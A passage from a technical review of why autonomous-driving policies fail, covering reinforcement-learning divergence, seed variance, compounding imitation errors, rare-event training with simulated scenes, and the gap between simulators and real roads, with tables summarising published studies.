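When the algorithm updates state 1, it moves the estimate w toward γ × 2w, so w changes in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. If γ is more than ½, the update pushes w away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 updates take w from 1 to about 2,200. Updates to state 2 pull w back toward zero. An algorithm that learns from its own policy's experience updates state 2 often enough for w to converge, but one that learns from a different mix of experience may not.

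*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) presents a larger counterexample, now known as Baird's counterexample, with seven states, two actions and eight weights. All the rewards are again zero. The algorithm evaluates a policy that always takes the action leading to the seventh state, but it learns from data generated by a policy that takes that action only one time in seven. The weights grow without limit. The training data include every state equally often, and the model can represent the right answer, so neither a missing state nor a weak model explains the failure. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize any fixed objective, so their updates aren't guaranteed to reduce the error.

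Such divergence requires a combination that researchers call the deadly triad: bootstrapping, a model that shares weights between states, and data from a policy other than the one the algorithm is learning about. Many successful systems combine all three. To find out how often this combination fails, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of a standard algorithm, deep Q-learning, on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. No run diverged without limit. But in 61% of the runs with the plainest form of the algorithm, value estimates exceeded 100, the largest value possible under the games' scoring. Estimates often passed a million and then came back down. Bootstrapping from a separate, slowly updated copy of the network made these impossibly high estimates much less common.

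Unlimited divergence is mostly a theoretical danger for modern networks, though temporary instability is common. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes Q-learning with shared weights as not fully understood and gives a provably stable variant for linear models.

Training can also get stuck without diverging. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a popular reward function that adds up points for speed, position and direction. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of simulated driving steps the algorithm uses to estimate each change to the policy. The average driving score was 34 out of 100 with 256 steps but only 2 with 1,024. On many routes the car hardly drove, because a stationary car still earns points for good position and direction.

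This is a failure to converge, since the simulator and the scoring rule were the same in both cases and a much better policy was attainable. The failure may have been temporary, because when training ended the policy had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. The larger mini-batch raised the score from 21 to 38 under a simpler rule that rewards progress along the route.

Training that ends too soon is a simpler cause of some failures. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions Q-learning agents that remained far from convergence because their training runs were shortened.

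### When two training runs disagree

If training converges reliably, repeating it with a different random seed should give a policy that drives about equally well. The seed is a number that determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained the same imitation model 12 times in the CARLA simulator, changing only the random seed. Success meant reaching a destination in time without a collision. In dense traffic, the success rate could vary by up to 42% between seeds. Pretraining part of the network on photographs reduced this variation from 42% to 38% in dense traffic and from 23% to 4% on empty streets. For the same model, *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that the best seed had twice the average success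 rate of the worst.

The runs also failed in different ways. One policy braked too little and tended to hit the vehicle ahead, while another stopped so often, even when there was no danger, that it ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the random seed may determine which minimum training reaches.

If one training run has a much higher training loss than another, it has failed to find a solution as good as the other's. But if two runs fit the recordings equally well and disagree only where the recordings don't determine the right action, both have converged, and the difference between them belongs to the road gap. The second explanation is plausible here, because the team stopped training only after the error on held-out recordings had risen at three checks in a row. The driving results alone can't show which explanation is correct.

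Newer models vary much less between training runs on standard tests. *CLOVER* (2026) reports three runs whose scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, differ by less than 0.02 points out of 100. Harder tests can still show larger differences. For one design in *VLG-Drive* (2026), three runs are within 0.3 points of each other on an ordinary test but 2 points apart on a hard one. *PRISM* (2026) reports significant variance between repeated runs, particularly in collision rates, though it has only two runs per model. It therefore compares models mainly by how far their planned paths are from the human driver's. A developer still cannot infer from a stable average score that the collision rate is stable too, and *PRISM* notes that published results commonly omit any measure of variation.

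### How imitation creates its own coverage gap

Even after a policy that learns by imitation has converged on excellent recordings of the right roads, its own mistakes can put it in situations that the recordings lack, as when the car brakes late for a school bus.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast a policy's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in states the human visited. In the worst case, one mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state and it gets every later step wrong, so a mistake at step t of a T-step drive leads to T − t more. Summing over all the steps gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes, which is within the general bound of εT².

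A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, it has a 0.6% chance of making a first mistake in that minute. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would average 0.006 mistakes a minute. If a mistake makes every later decision in that minute wrong, it leads to about 300 more on average, and the car averages 1.8 mistakes a minute. In that case, a drive ten times as long would have about a hundred times as many mistakes.

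Longer training on the same recordings doesn't solve this, since ε can already be as low as the model and the data allow. Ross and colleagues tested whether more recordings of good driving would help. They had a person steer a kart around a track in a racing game and trained a simple policy on the recorded laps. The track floats in space, so karts can fall off it. Training on more laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake.

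Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. After each round of driving, the team adds the states the policy reached, with the expert's labels, to the earlier data and retrains the policy. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy trained only on the program's own play often got stuck against obstacles, a position the program had never been in. A policy trained with DAgger learned to get free.

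In theory, DAgger reduces the growth in mistakes from T² to roughly uTε, where u is the most harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a car brakes slightly late but still has room to stop, u is small. When a child is already too close for any driver to avoid, u is large, and labels collected at that point come too late to help. In a simulator, DAgger can fill gaps in the training data that arise when the policy makes mistakes near a simulated bus, but it can't add data about a bus that the simulator doesn't include.

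### Is quadratic growth inevitable?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that T² growth is not inevitable in imitation learning. They train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the model uses one set of weights throughout and can represent the expert, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage over plain imitation. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

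Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for actions such as steering, which vary smoothly instead of coming from a short list. They prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the machine tends to settle by itself after a disturbance. For example, if a deviation grew by 5% per step, a car that started 1 centimeter off its path would be 1.3 meters off after 100 steps.

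The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same controls, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own machine stable but would make small errors grow on the other. The learner cannot tell from the expert recordings which machine it has, so it could copy the wrong expert's corrections. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but the learner would no longer be imitating the expert.

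These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that a learner can match the expert's exact action, which is realistic when choosing from a list of moves but not when setting a steering angle. The exponential result is a worst case that applies to smooth policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when a policy chose several actions at a time or used a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. They also proved that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread out enough.

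*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies: choosing actions in groups and deliberately collecting more varied data. Codevilla and colleagues similarly added noise to their expert's controls, which increased the number of states in the recordings. Both theories imply that driving recordings should include recoveries, but they predict different results for a policy trained without them.

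### Rare events, where the two faults meet

Even if a simulator includes a situation at its true frequency, so that the coverage gap in the loss equation is zero, the situation may come up too rarely for the policy to learn from it.

The rule for estimating a crash rate from simulated runs applies here too. For an event with probability p, the relative error in its estimated contribution to learning after n training examples is about 1/√(np). If p is one in a million, this gives:

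| Training examples | Expected occurrences | Relative error | Chance of no occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10% | Practically zero |

Even these errors are too low if the event takes different forms, because the figures cover only the number of occurrences.

A rare event affects training unevenly. If it makes up one in a million examples and each training step uses 1,000, about 999 steps in 1,000 contain no instance of it and push the policy toward better ordinary driving. In the remaining step, the event makes up one example in 1,000, a thousand times its true share, and may pull the policy sharply in another direction.

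Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity and give a theorem about the gradient, the estimated direction in which training should change the weights. They compare an estimate from all the examples with one that sets the contribution of every non-dangerous example to zero. Both are right on average, but for a dangerous event with probability 10⁻ʳ, the first estimate has at least 10ʳ times the variance of the second, or at least a million times when r = 6.

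The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual ordinary examples produce gradients about as large as those from dangerous ones. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are random. It is less convincing later, because a policy that already drives well in ordinary traffic should get only small corrections there. The simpler problem in the table remains throughout training, because a policy cannot learn reliably from one or two examples.

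Liu and Feng add that the problem gets worse as a system improves, because a safer policy has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from in its own driving. They also estimate that in perception tasks that matter for safety, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods of rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

Whether to call this a coverage gap or a training failure depends on whether we compare the road with the simulator or with the training set. The simulator covers everything that happens on the road, so the whole fault counts as shortfall in the loss equation. But a training set of a million examples has a 37% chance of missing the event. If it does, it has a coverage gap in the ordinary sense, and an algorithm could converge perfectly on it without learning anything about the event.

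The two problems still need different fixes. If the simulator can produce the event, the developer can run the simulator for longer, or make the event more frequent and use importance sampling to correct the weights. If the simulator cannot produce the event, somebody has to find out that it exists and add it to the simulator.

### A wrong objective and a model that is too weak

The loss equation describes how well a policy drives only if the loss measures what people care about. Otherwise, a policy can have a low loss in the simulator and on the road and still drive badly.

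Jaeger and colleagues found an example in the scoring rule that adds up several rewards. At a red light, the rule rewards the car for staying at the right speed, which is zero. Traffic lights in CARLA have long reds and short greens, so some policies learned to wait through the green and collect more points at the next red. Many training runs eventually abandoned this habit, which suggests that it came partly from training getting stuck. But the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red. The team's simpler rule removed the incentive by making the total reward finite, so the car has nothing more to gain once it completes its route.

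Imitation learning can also have the wrong objective. If human drivers in the recordings illegally pass 1 in 100 stopped school buses, a policy that copies them perfectly will do so at the same rate, even though it has converged to the lowest possible loss and has no coverage gap.

A model that is too weak has a high error floor. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assuming realizability, which means that the model can represent the expert's policy. A model may be too weak because it has too few weights or too little information. Codevilla and colleagues found that larger networks reacted better to moving objects and traffic lights. They also gave the policy the car's speed as an input, because a single camera image doesn't show it and the policy needs it to learn when to accelerate or brake.

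A stronger model can also help or hinder convergence. In the two-state example, adding one adjustable weight lets the diverging values recover and reach zero. In the Atari experiments, however, larger networks produced unrealistic values more often than smaller ones, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected.

### Tests that tell the faults apart

A crash alone doesn't show what caused it. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that two collisions with the same score can have different causes, such as recognizing another vehicle too late, attending to irrelevant parts of the road, or steering unstably. Developers can distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time.

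Training for longer mainly shows whether learning was unfinished. If the training loss is still falling, more steps may help, as they might have for Jaeger and colleagues' nearly stationary car. A flat loss is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have reached the best available policy or got stuck far from it.

Retraining the model with different random seeds helps distinguish a coverage gap from a failure to converge. If some runs reach a much lower training loss than others, the rest have failed to converge. If every run has a low training loss and fails in the same situation, the likely cause is in the data, the objective or the simulator.

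*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) gives an example of the second pattern. It compares driving models trained on an ordinary split of a dataset, in which training drives pass through some of the test places, with the same models trained on a split by geography. DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher with the ordinary split than with the geographic one at test places that had a training drive, but only 0.7 points higher at the others. The advantage at places with a training drive appeared in all 18 pairings of training runs (two models, with three seeds on each split), so the places included in the training data explain it, rather than bad luck with a seed.

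The added examples have to show the situation in which the car failed. More data with the same mix of situations can make the car drive worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and got most of their best results with 10 hours. In the recordings, a car stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so the policy learned to stay stopped because it was stopped. The share of drives that failed for this reason rose as the team added data.

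If adding the right examples fixes the fault, the situation was either missing from the old training data or too rare in it, and searching that data can show which. Because of the seesaw problem, the developer also has to check that other behavior hasn't gotten worse.

To replay a failure, engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator and let the policy drive through it. If the car fails again, the simulator can represent the problem, so engineers can use it for the other tests. If the car drives correctly, the simulator probably misrepresents something that mattered on the road. Engineers should also check how the objective scores the drive, because a good score for a failure suggests that the objective is wrong.

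| Fault | Train longer | Change the seed | Add examples of the situation | Replay the failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to converge | May help, unless training is stuck or diverging | Training loss often varies widely | Unreliable | Fails, often along with ordinary scenes |
| Situation missing from training | No help | Most runs fail | Helps | Fails once engineers have built the scene |
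| Situation present but too rare | Helps if training keeps drawing new examples | Some runs may learn it | Helps | Fails in most runs |
| Unfaithful simulator | No help, and may make it worse | Most runs fail on the road | Road data may help, but more simulated data won't | Usually drives correctly |
| Wrong objective | No help, and may make it worse | Most runs share the fault | Helps only if the labels or scoring change | Fails but scores well |
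| Model too weak | No help | All runs have a high training loss | Little help, or other behavior gets worse | Fails and scores badly |
| *Could an outsider run the test?* | Only with the training code and data | Only with the training code and data | Only with the training code and data | Only with the driving software and a record of the scene |

These are typical results, and a car can have several faults at once. For more evidence, Do and colleagues measure which parts of the image influenced a decision, how uncertain the policy was and how steady its controls were. They then use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to propose a diagnosis. This can distinguish a policy that failed to detect a stationary bus from one that detected it but didn't brake, but it requires access to the policy's network.

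Outsiders can run all four tests on research models whose developers publish the code and data, which Codevilla et al. and Jaeger et al. said they would do. To test a commercial robotaxi, outsiders would need the developer's cooperation or the legal power to compel it. Watching more cars in the same fleet can't replace retraining with a different seed, because the cars normally run copies of the same trained policy.

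An outsider with access to a car could stage the scene on a closed track and change one feature at a time, such as whether the bus's stop arm is folded or extended. This would show which feature the car mishandles, but not whether the training data had no stop arms, had too few, or had examples that the model failed to learn from.

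## Experiments that train and test on simulated rare events

Several teams have tried to fix faults by adding simulated examples of a rare situation to the training data, and most report large gains. The significance of a gain depends on the baseline and on whether the team tested in the simulator that supplied the examples, in a different simulator, on recorded drives or on a real road.

### A truck that looks like a tree

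Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, began with a fault in perception. When a truck hauls large trees, the branches hide nearly all of its body from a driver behind it. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They trained a detector, the part of the software that finds objects, on 50,000 real clips and then trained it again with 500 synthetic clips of tree-hauling trucks added:

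| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Score on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same clips plus 500 synthetic ones | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test set contained 99 labeled examples, so the detector went from finding one of them to finding 69. Its score on ordinary objects, which also penalizes false alarms, barely changed.

The synthetic clips came from M4World, a world model that generates matching camera video and lidar. For each object in a scene, an engineer can specify a position, a category, a reference picture and a written description. The general version of the model couldn't reliably draw rare objects because, like the detector, it had been trained on ordinary driving. The team therefore trained it for a few hundred more steps, using clips of tree-hauling trucks for half of the examples and ordinary driving for the rest. They changed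 only a small set of added weights so that the model would keep its other abilities.

Someone first had to notice that the detector missed these trucks, decide that the problem was worth fixing, and find the few real clips. The generator then produced many more examples from them. Synthetic trucks made up about 1% of the new training set, more than 100,000 times the share of such trucks in the company's recordings.

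The result is good evidence that a lack of examples caused the fault, but weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a new truck of the same kind. M4World's recordings have ten frames a second, so a single ten-second clip could supply 99 labeled examples, and Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the test examples came from the clips they used to adapt the generator. If they did, the detector was trained on imitations of the trucks it was tested on. The team also didn't try a simpler remedy, repeating the few real clips many times during training, so we can't tell how much the variety of the synthetic clips helped.

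Instead of using real clips of a rare event, an engineer can edit one image, for example by replacing a bus with a tree-hauling truck, and let the model continue the scene. The engineer still has to think of the event to simulate. Cheng and colleagues show examples of this method but no detection scores.

Generated examples can also be wrong. A vision-language model judged that 59.1% of objects in M4World's videos matched their written descriptions, compared with 75.4% for real video and 11.6% for an earlier generator. An inaccurate tree may do little harm, but a generated school bus that folds its stop arm too early would teach a policy to drive on too early. Waymo's simulated tornado and elephant need a before-and-after test like the one Cheng and colleagues ran, because a convincing video shows only that the generator can draw them. The test would also have to include driving, since detecting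 the truck is only the first step toward avoiding it. Cheng and colleagues leave tests with a driving policy in the generated world to future work.

### Making dangerous traffic common enough to test

The tree-hauling truck was a rare object, but most work on simulated rare events concerns rare behavior by ordinary vehicles. This work began with testing, where researchers wanted to measure a crash rate without simulating billions of uneventful miles.

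In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues made an early measurement of how much simulating rare events could speed up testing, using a policy that drove from camera images on a simulated highway. Their method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary sampling, and their simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. They estimated the combined gain over road testing at 10 to 300 times per processor. The method treats the policy as a black box, so it works for any design. It also ranks the dangerous scenes by how likely they are in real traffic, so engineers know what to fix first.

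A twentyfold gain is still small when a crash occurs once in several million runs. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported gains of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They modeled ordinary traffic from recordings. In their tests, the surrounding vehicles drove normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments a neural network made one of them do something dangerous. The team used importance sampling to weight each resulting crash.

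The network has to learn which vehicle should misbehave and when. This is hard because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to crashes, which is the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe. In the "dense" part of the method, the team estimated, for each moment, whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as a second. They discarded the moments when it wasn't, joined up the rest and trained the network only on those.

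They first tried it on a simpler task, in which the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the automated car and received a reward of 20 for each crash it caused. Discarding the irrelevant steps removed 99.3% of the data. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps stalled at the start of training.

For the full method, the baseline was ordinary simulated traffic. The team counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

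| Simulated road | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million runs | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

In the altered highway traffic, the car crashed in about 1 run in 300, compared with 1 in 6 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The method also worked on a second driving model without retraining the network that controls the traffic.

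Feng and colleagues also checked that the weighted results matched ordinary traffic for each type and severity of crash. This check is less precise than the number of episodes suggests, because at the measured rate their roughly 234 million episodes in ordinary traffic would contain only about 37 crashes. If three of those were of one type, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from one-fifth to three times the observed rate.

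The more important limit is that Feng and colleagues define a correct estimate by their own simulated traffic. They call their estimate unbiased because on average it equals the one from that traffic, which they take to represent real roads because they built it entirely from recorded driving. The method therefore gets the simulator's estimate about 2,000 times faster, but it also leaves out any type of crash that the simulator lacks.

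The team also drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source automated driving system Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. One was a 4-kilometer highway loop and the other was Mcity, the university's mock town. The car responded to virtual traffic synchronized with its position. Unlike a pure simulation, this tests the software together with a real car's steering and braking. But the simulator still generated the other vehicles and determined which dangerous maneuvers they could make.

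### Training on near misses, and the seesaw

Feng and colleagues left training for later work. A test scene only has to cause a crash, but a training scene has to be hard enough to teach the car something and easy enough that the car can succeed. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) addresses this by training the car and an opponent in turns. The opponent learns to attack the current version of the car, then the car learns to evade it and keep driving. Because the opponent keeps learning, it can stay slightly ahead of the car, while a fixed opponent would soon become too easy or stay too hard.

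In 2026, Liu's group at Michigan published a study of training self-driving cars on both crashes and near misses. According to University of Michigan Engineering, when a car fails a test, programmers can design a new neural network, which is slow and expensive, or change the training data. Their instinct is to add crashes, to teach the network what to avoid. Liu's group found that training works better when the data also includes near misses, which show the car getting out of trouble and are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. The team reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity.

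The university's announcement doesn't define "safety performance" or give the baseline, and in one place it describes the gain as "up to 90%". The difference between these readings could be large, because of the seesaw problem. One set of weights controls the car in every situation, so training that changes its response to one situation can change its response to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has 10 crashes per million miles when other drivers cut in and 1 when it merges. Engineers retrain it on simulated cut-ins:

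| Crashes per million miles | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other drivers cutting in | 10 | 1 | −90% |
| Merging | 1 | 6 | +500% |
| Total | 11 | 7 | −36% |

A test of only cut-ins would show a 90% improvement, while a test of both cut-ins and merges would show a 36% improvement overall. An engineer who looked only at the overall figure would miss that merging had become six times as dangerous.

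Near misses may reduce this problem because they include the policy's successful responses to imminent danger. Training data that contain only crashes do nothing to reinforce those responses. This is a plausible explanation for the Michigan result, but confirming it would require comparing the two kinds of training on situations that neither had included.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, address the seesaw more directly. Their system, SAGE, estimates when the driving policy can't handle a situation, requests guidance and learns selectively from it. A signal they call "fear" also constrains retraining to limit the loss of existing skills. They report fewer safety violations in new and dangerous scenarios, with driving performance comparable to that of strong baseline policies. This should help most when the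 system can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. If the policy confidently mistook a school bus for a parked truck, SAGE would probably not request guidance.

Changing a policy can reduce one fault while worsening another, even without retraining. Gu and colleagues added a language model to a simple rule-based planner to handle scenes that require interpretation, such as those with a police officer's signals or an area the car should not enter. The language model raised the planner's overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. When they also let it stop the car, the penalty for entering forbidden areas fell from 0.561 to 0.146. But the car avoided those areas by staying still, so its progress in those scenes fell from 0.600 to 0.395, and the overall score dropped to 0.309.

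A car can still be far from safe after a real 90% reduction in its crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a simulated test of Autoware on a route around Mcity. In about 3,500 runs, each ending with a crash or a completed lap, Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. At the study's human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles. If its developers reduced that rate by 90%, it would still crash about 100 times as often as the average human driver.

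The same assessment found a fault at a small roundabout, which it could detect because the test route went through there. The testers reported the fault to Autoware's developers, whose proposed fix solved the problem. Simulation works well for this kind of repair because engineers can rerun the failed scene as often as they like.

### Searching for a policy's own weaknesses

A developer can also generate scenes that target the faults of one policy. Do and colleagues use a language model to turn each diagnosis from their SPHINX system into new scenes for retraining. If the policy detects a stationary bus but doesn't brake, for example, the new scenes train it to recognize obstacles, including partly hidden ones, and respond to them.

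The team retrained four driving policies, ranging from a simple 2016 network to a 2026 planner. They compared SPHINX with two earlier generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which rely more on a language model's general knowledge of traffic. The tests covered five kinds of scene: a driver cutting in from the left, sudden braking, a parked vehicle pulling out, a conflict at an intersection, and a wrong-way driver. A policy succeeded if it finished without an infraction.

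| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

Every generator improved every policy, and the generators ranked in the same order each time, so the benefit of diagnosing the fault first is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. The design doesn't support Do and colleagues' claim of strong generalization, however. They made the test set by pooling critical scenes from the generators they were comparing, so SPHINX's policies were tested partly on scenes that SPHINX had generated. All the driving also took place in simulation. The table shows that a policy can learn to handle five kinds of danger that its developers had named, but not how it would handle a kind they hadn't.

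SPHINX also rejects scenes that the simulator can't run, that violate physics or in which other road users break traffic rules, because Do and colleagues want to be sure that a failure is the policy's own fault and that a good driver could have avoided it. That is reasonable for diagnosing failures, but human drivers do run red lights, and a robotaxi has to cope with them. The team can't have applied the traffic-rule filter very strictly, since one of their five kinds of scene has a wrong-way driver.

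Gu and colleagues built their scenes by hand, without targeting the weaknesses of any one policy. On the collision-prone scenes, the best of eight planners scored 0.651 out of 1 on a measure that combines safety with progress. The planner that made the most progress, at 0.935, scored only 0.425 for safety. It had been trained on ordinary recordings, which evidently prepared it better to keep moving than to deal with surprises.

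Simulated tests of rare events need checking because the planned event doesn't always happen. In ten types of scenario where the team could verify what happened, the simulated people and vehicles carried out the intended behavior 88.9% of the time. In the other runs, about one in nine, a car that passed may never have faced the problem that the designers wanted to test.

### Practice without a list of scenarios

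Self-play can produce rare situations that nobody has described. When thousands of simulated road users pursue their own goals, some of them will block, surprise or hit one another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience an hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

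They then tested the policy on three benchmarks built by other groups, including some made from recorded traffic, and it outperformed the best earlier policies. This is stronger evidence than a test in the training simulator, because the roads and the other drivers' behavior came from elsewhere. The policy had learned something about traffic in general, not just how its own copies drive.

In simulation, the policy also averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 3.8 million miles, roughly seven times the distance Americans drive per reported crash, based on the rate Kalra and Paddock used. But the two figures measure different things, because the human figure includes crashes from any cause, such as ice, worn tires and animals, while the policy's figure includes only incidents that can happen in the simulator.

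Self-play can therefore produce new arrangements of the things a simulator contains, which helps with combinations that no engineer could list. It doesn't add new kinds of objects, such as stop arms, or new traffic laws.

### How much of the danger is on the list?

The training experiments measure how far a team can reduce the harm from situations it has named. Call that fraction f, and let h be the share of all harm on the road that comes from those situations. If retraining changes nothing else, total harm falls by h × f. With f at 90%, the effect depends heavily on h:

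| Share of harm from named situations (h) | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 72% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 10% | 9% |

The seesaw can make the real reduction smaller, because any new faults add to the total. The experiments provide good evidence that f can be high for tree-hauling trucks, Autoware's roundabout and the five kinds of scene in SPHINX. They don't measure h, which depends on situations that the teams didn't include, so h has to be estimated with data from real roads.

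To test whether training on named situations helps with others, a team could retrain a policy on four of SPHINX's five kinds of scene, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each kind. In a better version, outsiders would choose the test scenes after training had ended and keep them secret until the test. If the policy improved nearly as much on the hidden scenes as on the ones it had practiced, it would matter less that the list of training scenarios was short. If it improved only on the practiced ones, each unnamed situation would remain as dangerous as before until someone identified it.

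## Studies that compare simulation with the road

Most of the training experiments scored their policies in a simulator, so their results apply to real roads only as far as the simulator resembles those roads. To check the resemblance, researchers run the same test in simulation and on the road, or compare simulated situations with recorded ones. A car may pass a simulated test and fail the real one, which gives its developer false confidence. It may also fail in simulation and pass on the road, which leads engineers to investigate a fault that lies in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody looks for the fault.

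### Four parts of the gap

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, sorted 235 studies by the part of the gap they address:

| Part of the gap | Example with a school bus | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor appearance | The simulated stop arm is easier to see than a real one | 105 |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated car stops too quickly on a wet road | 40 |
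| Behavior of other road users | Simulated children never run back across the street | 36 |
| Choice of scenarios | The simulator has no school buses | 79 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, and another 22 cover the gap as a whole. The 79 studies of scenarios include some about how accurately a simulator represents the road, so probably fewer than 79 examine whether it contains the right situations.

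Sensor appearance, vehicle physics and the behavior of other road users affect how a policy performs in situations the simulator contains. They make up the sim-to-real gap, which is the sum with r − s in the loss equation. The choice of scenarios produces the coverage gap, which is the sum with P − Q. Researchers often call both gaps the "reality gap".

Few of the studies examine whether a discrepancy between simulation and the road affects crashes. In the survey, 107 studies compare sensor or perception software output, but only 34 compare safety outcomes such as collisions. This matters because a more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time.

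### The same car in a simulator and on a track

In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared how lane-keeping models drove a small physical car and a simulated copy of it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco wrote in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that such studies mostly showed that a gap existed without isolating its causes.

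The 2025 team tried to find the causes, using a small car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network that steered from camera images and had learned from about 180,000 examples of real driving. The other located obstacles with lidar and used separate software to plan a path around them. Each system drove in a pure simulation and on the real track. The team also ran two hybrid tests, in which a real car moved around the track but received either fully simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track:

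| Course | System | Real track | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
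| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The simulator's results for the camera system were too pessimistic on the hard course and too optimistic in the unfamiliar room, so a developer couldn't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

The lidar system failed on the hard course because of errors in perception. When the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs both on the track and in simulation, and the average difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 meters to 0.25 meters. The simulated lidar had worked unrealistically well, which hid the fault.

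To measure vehicle physics separately, the team sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 meters, and the simulated car's was 0.81 meters smaller. In right turns the difference was only 0.16 meters, perhaps because the simulator was calibrated on right turns. Using a real car removes this error, but the camera system still failed every run on the hard course when its images were simulated, so the appearance of the sensor data mattered more than physics in this experiment.

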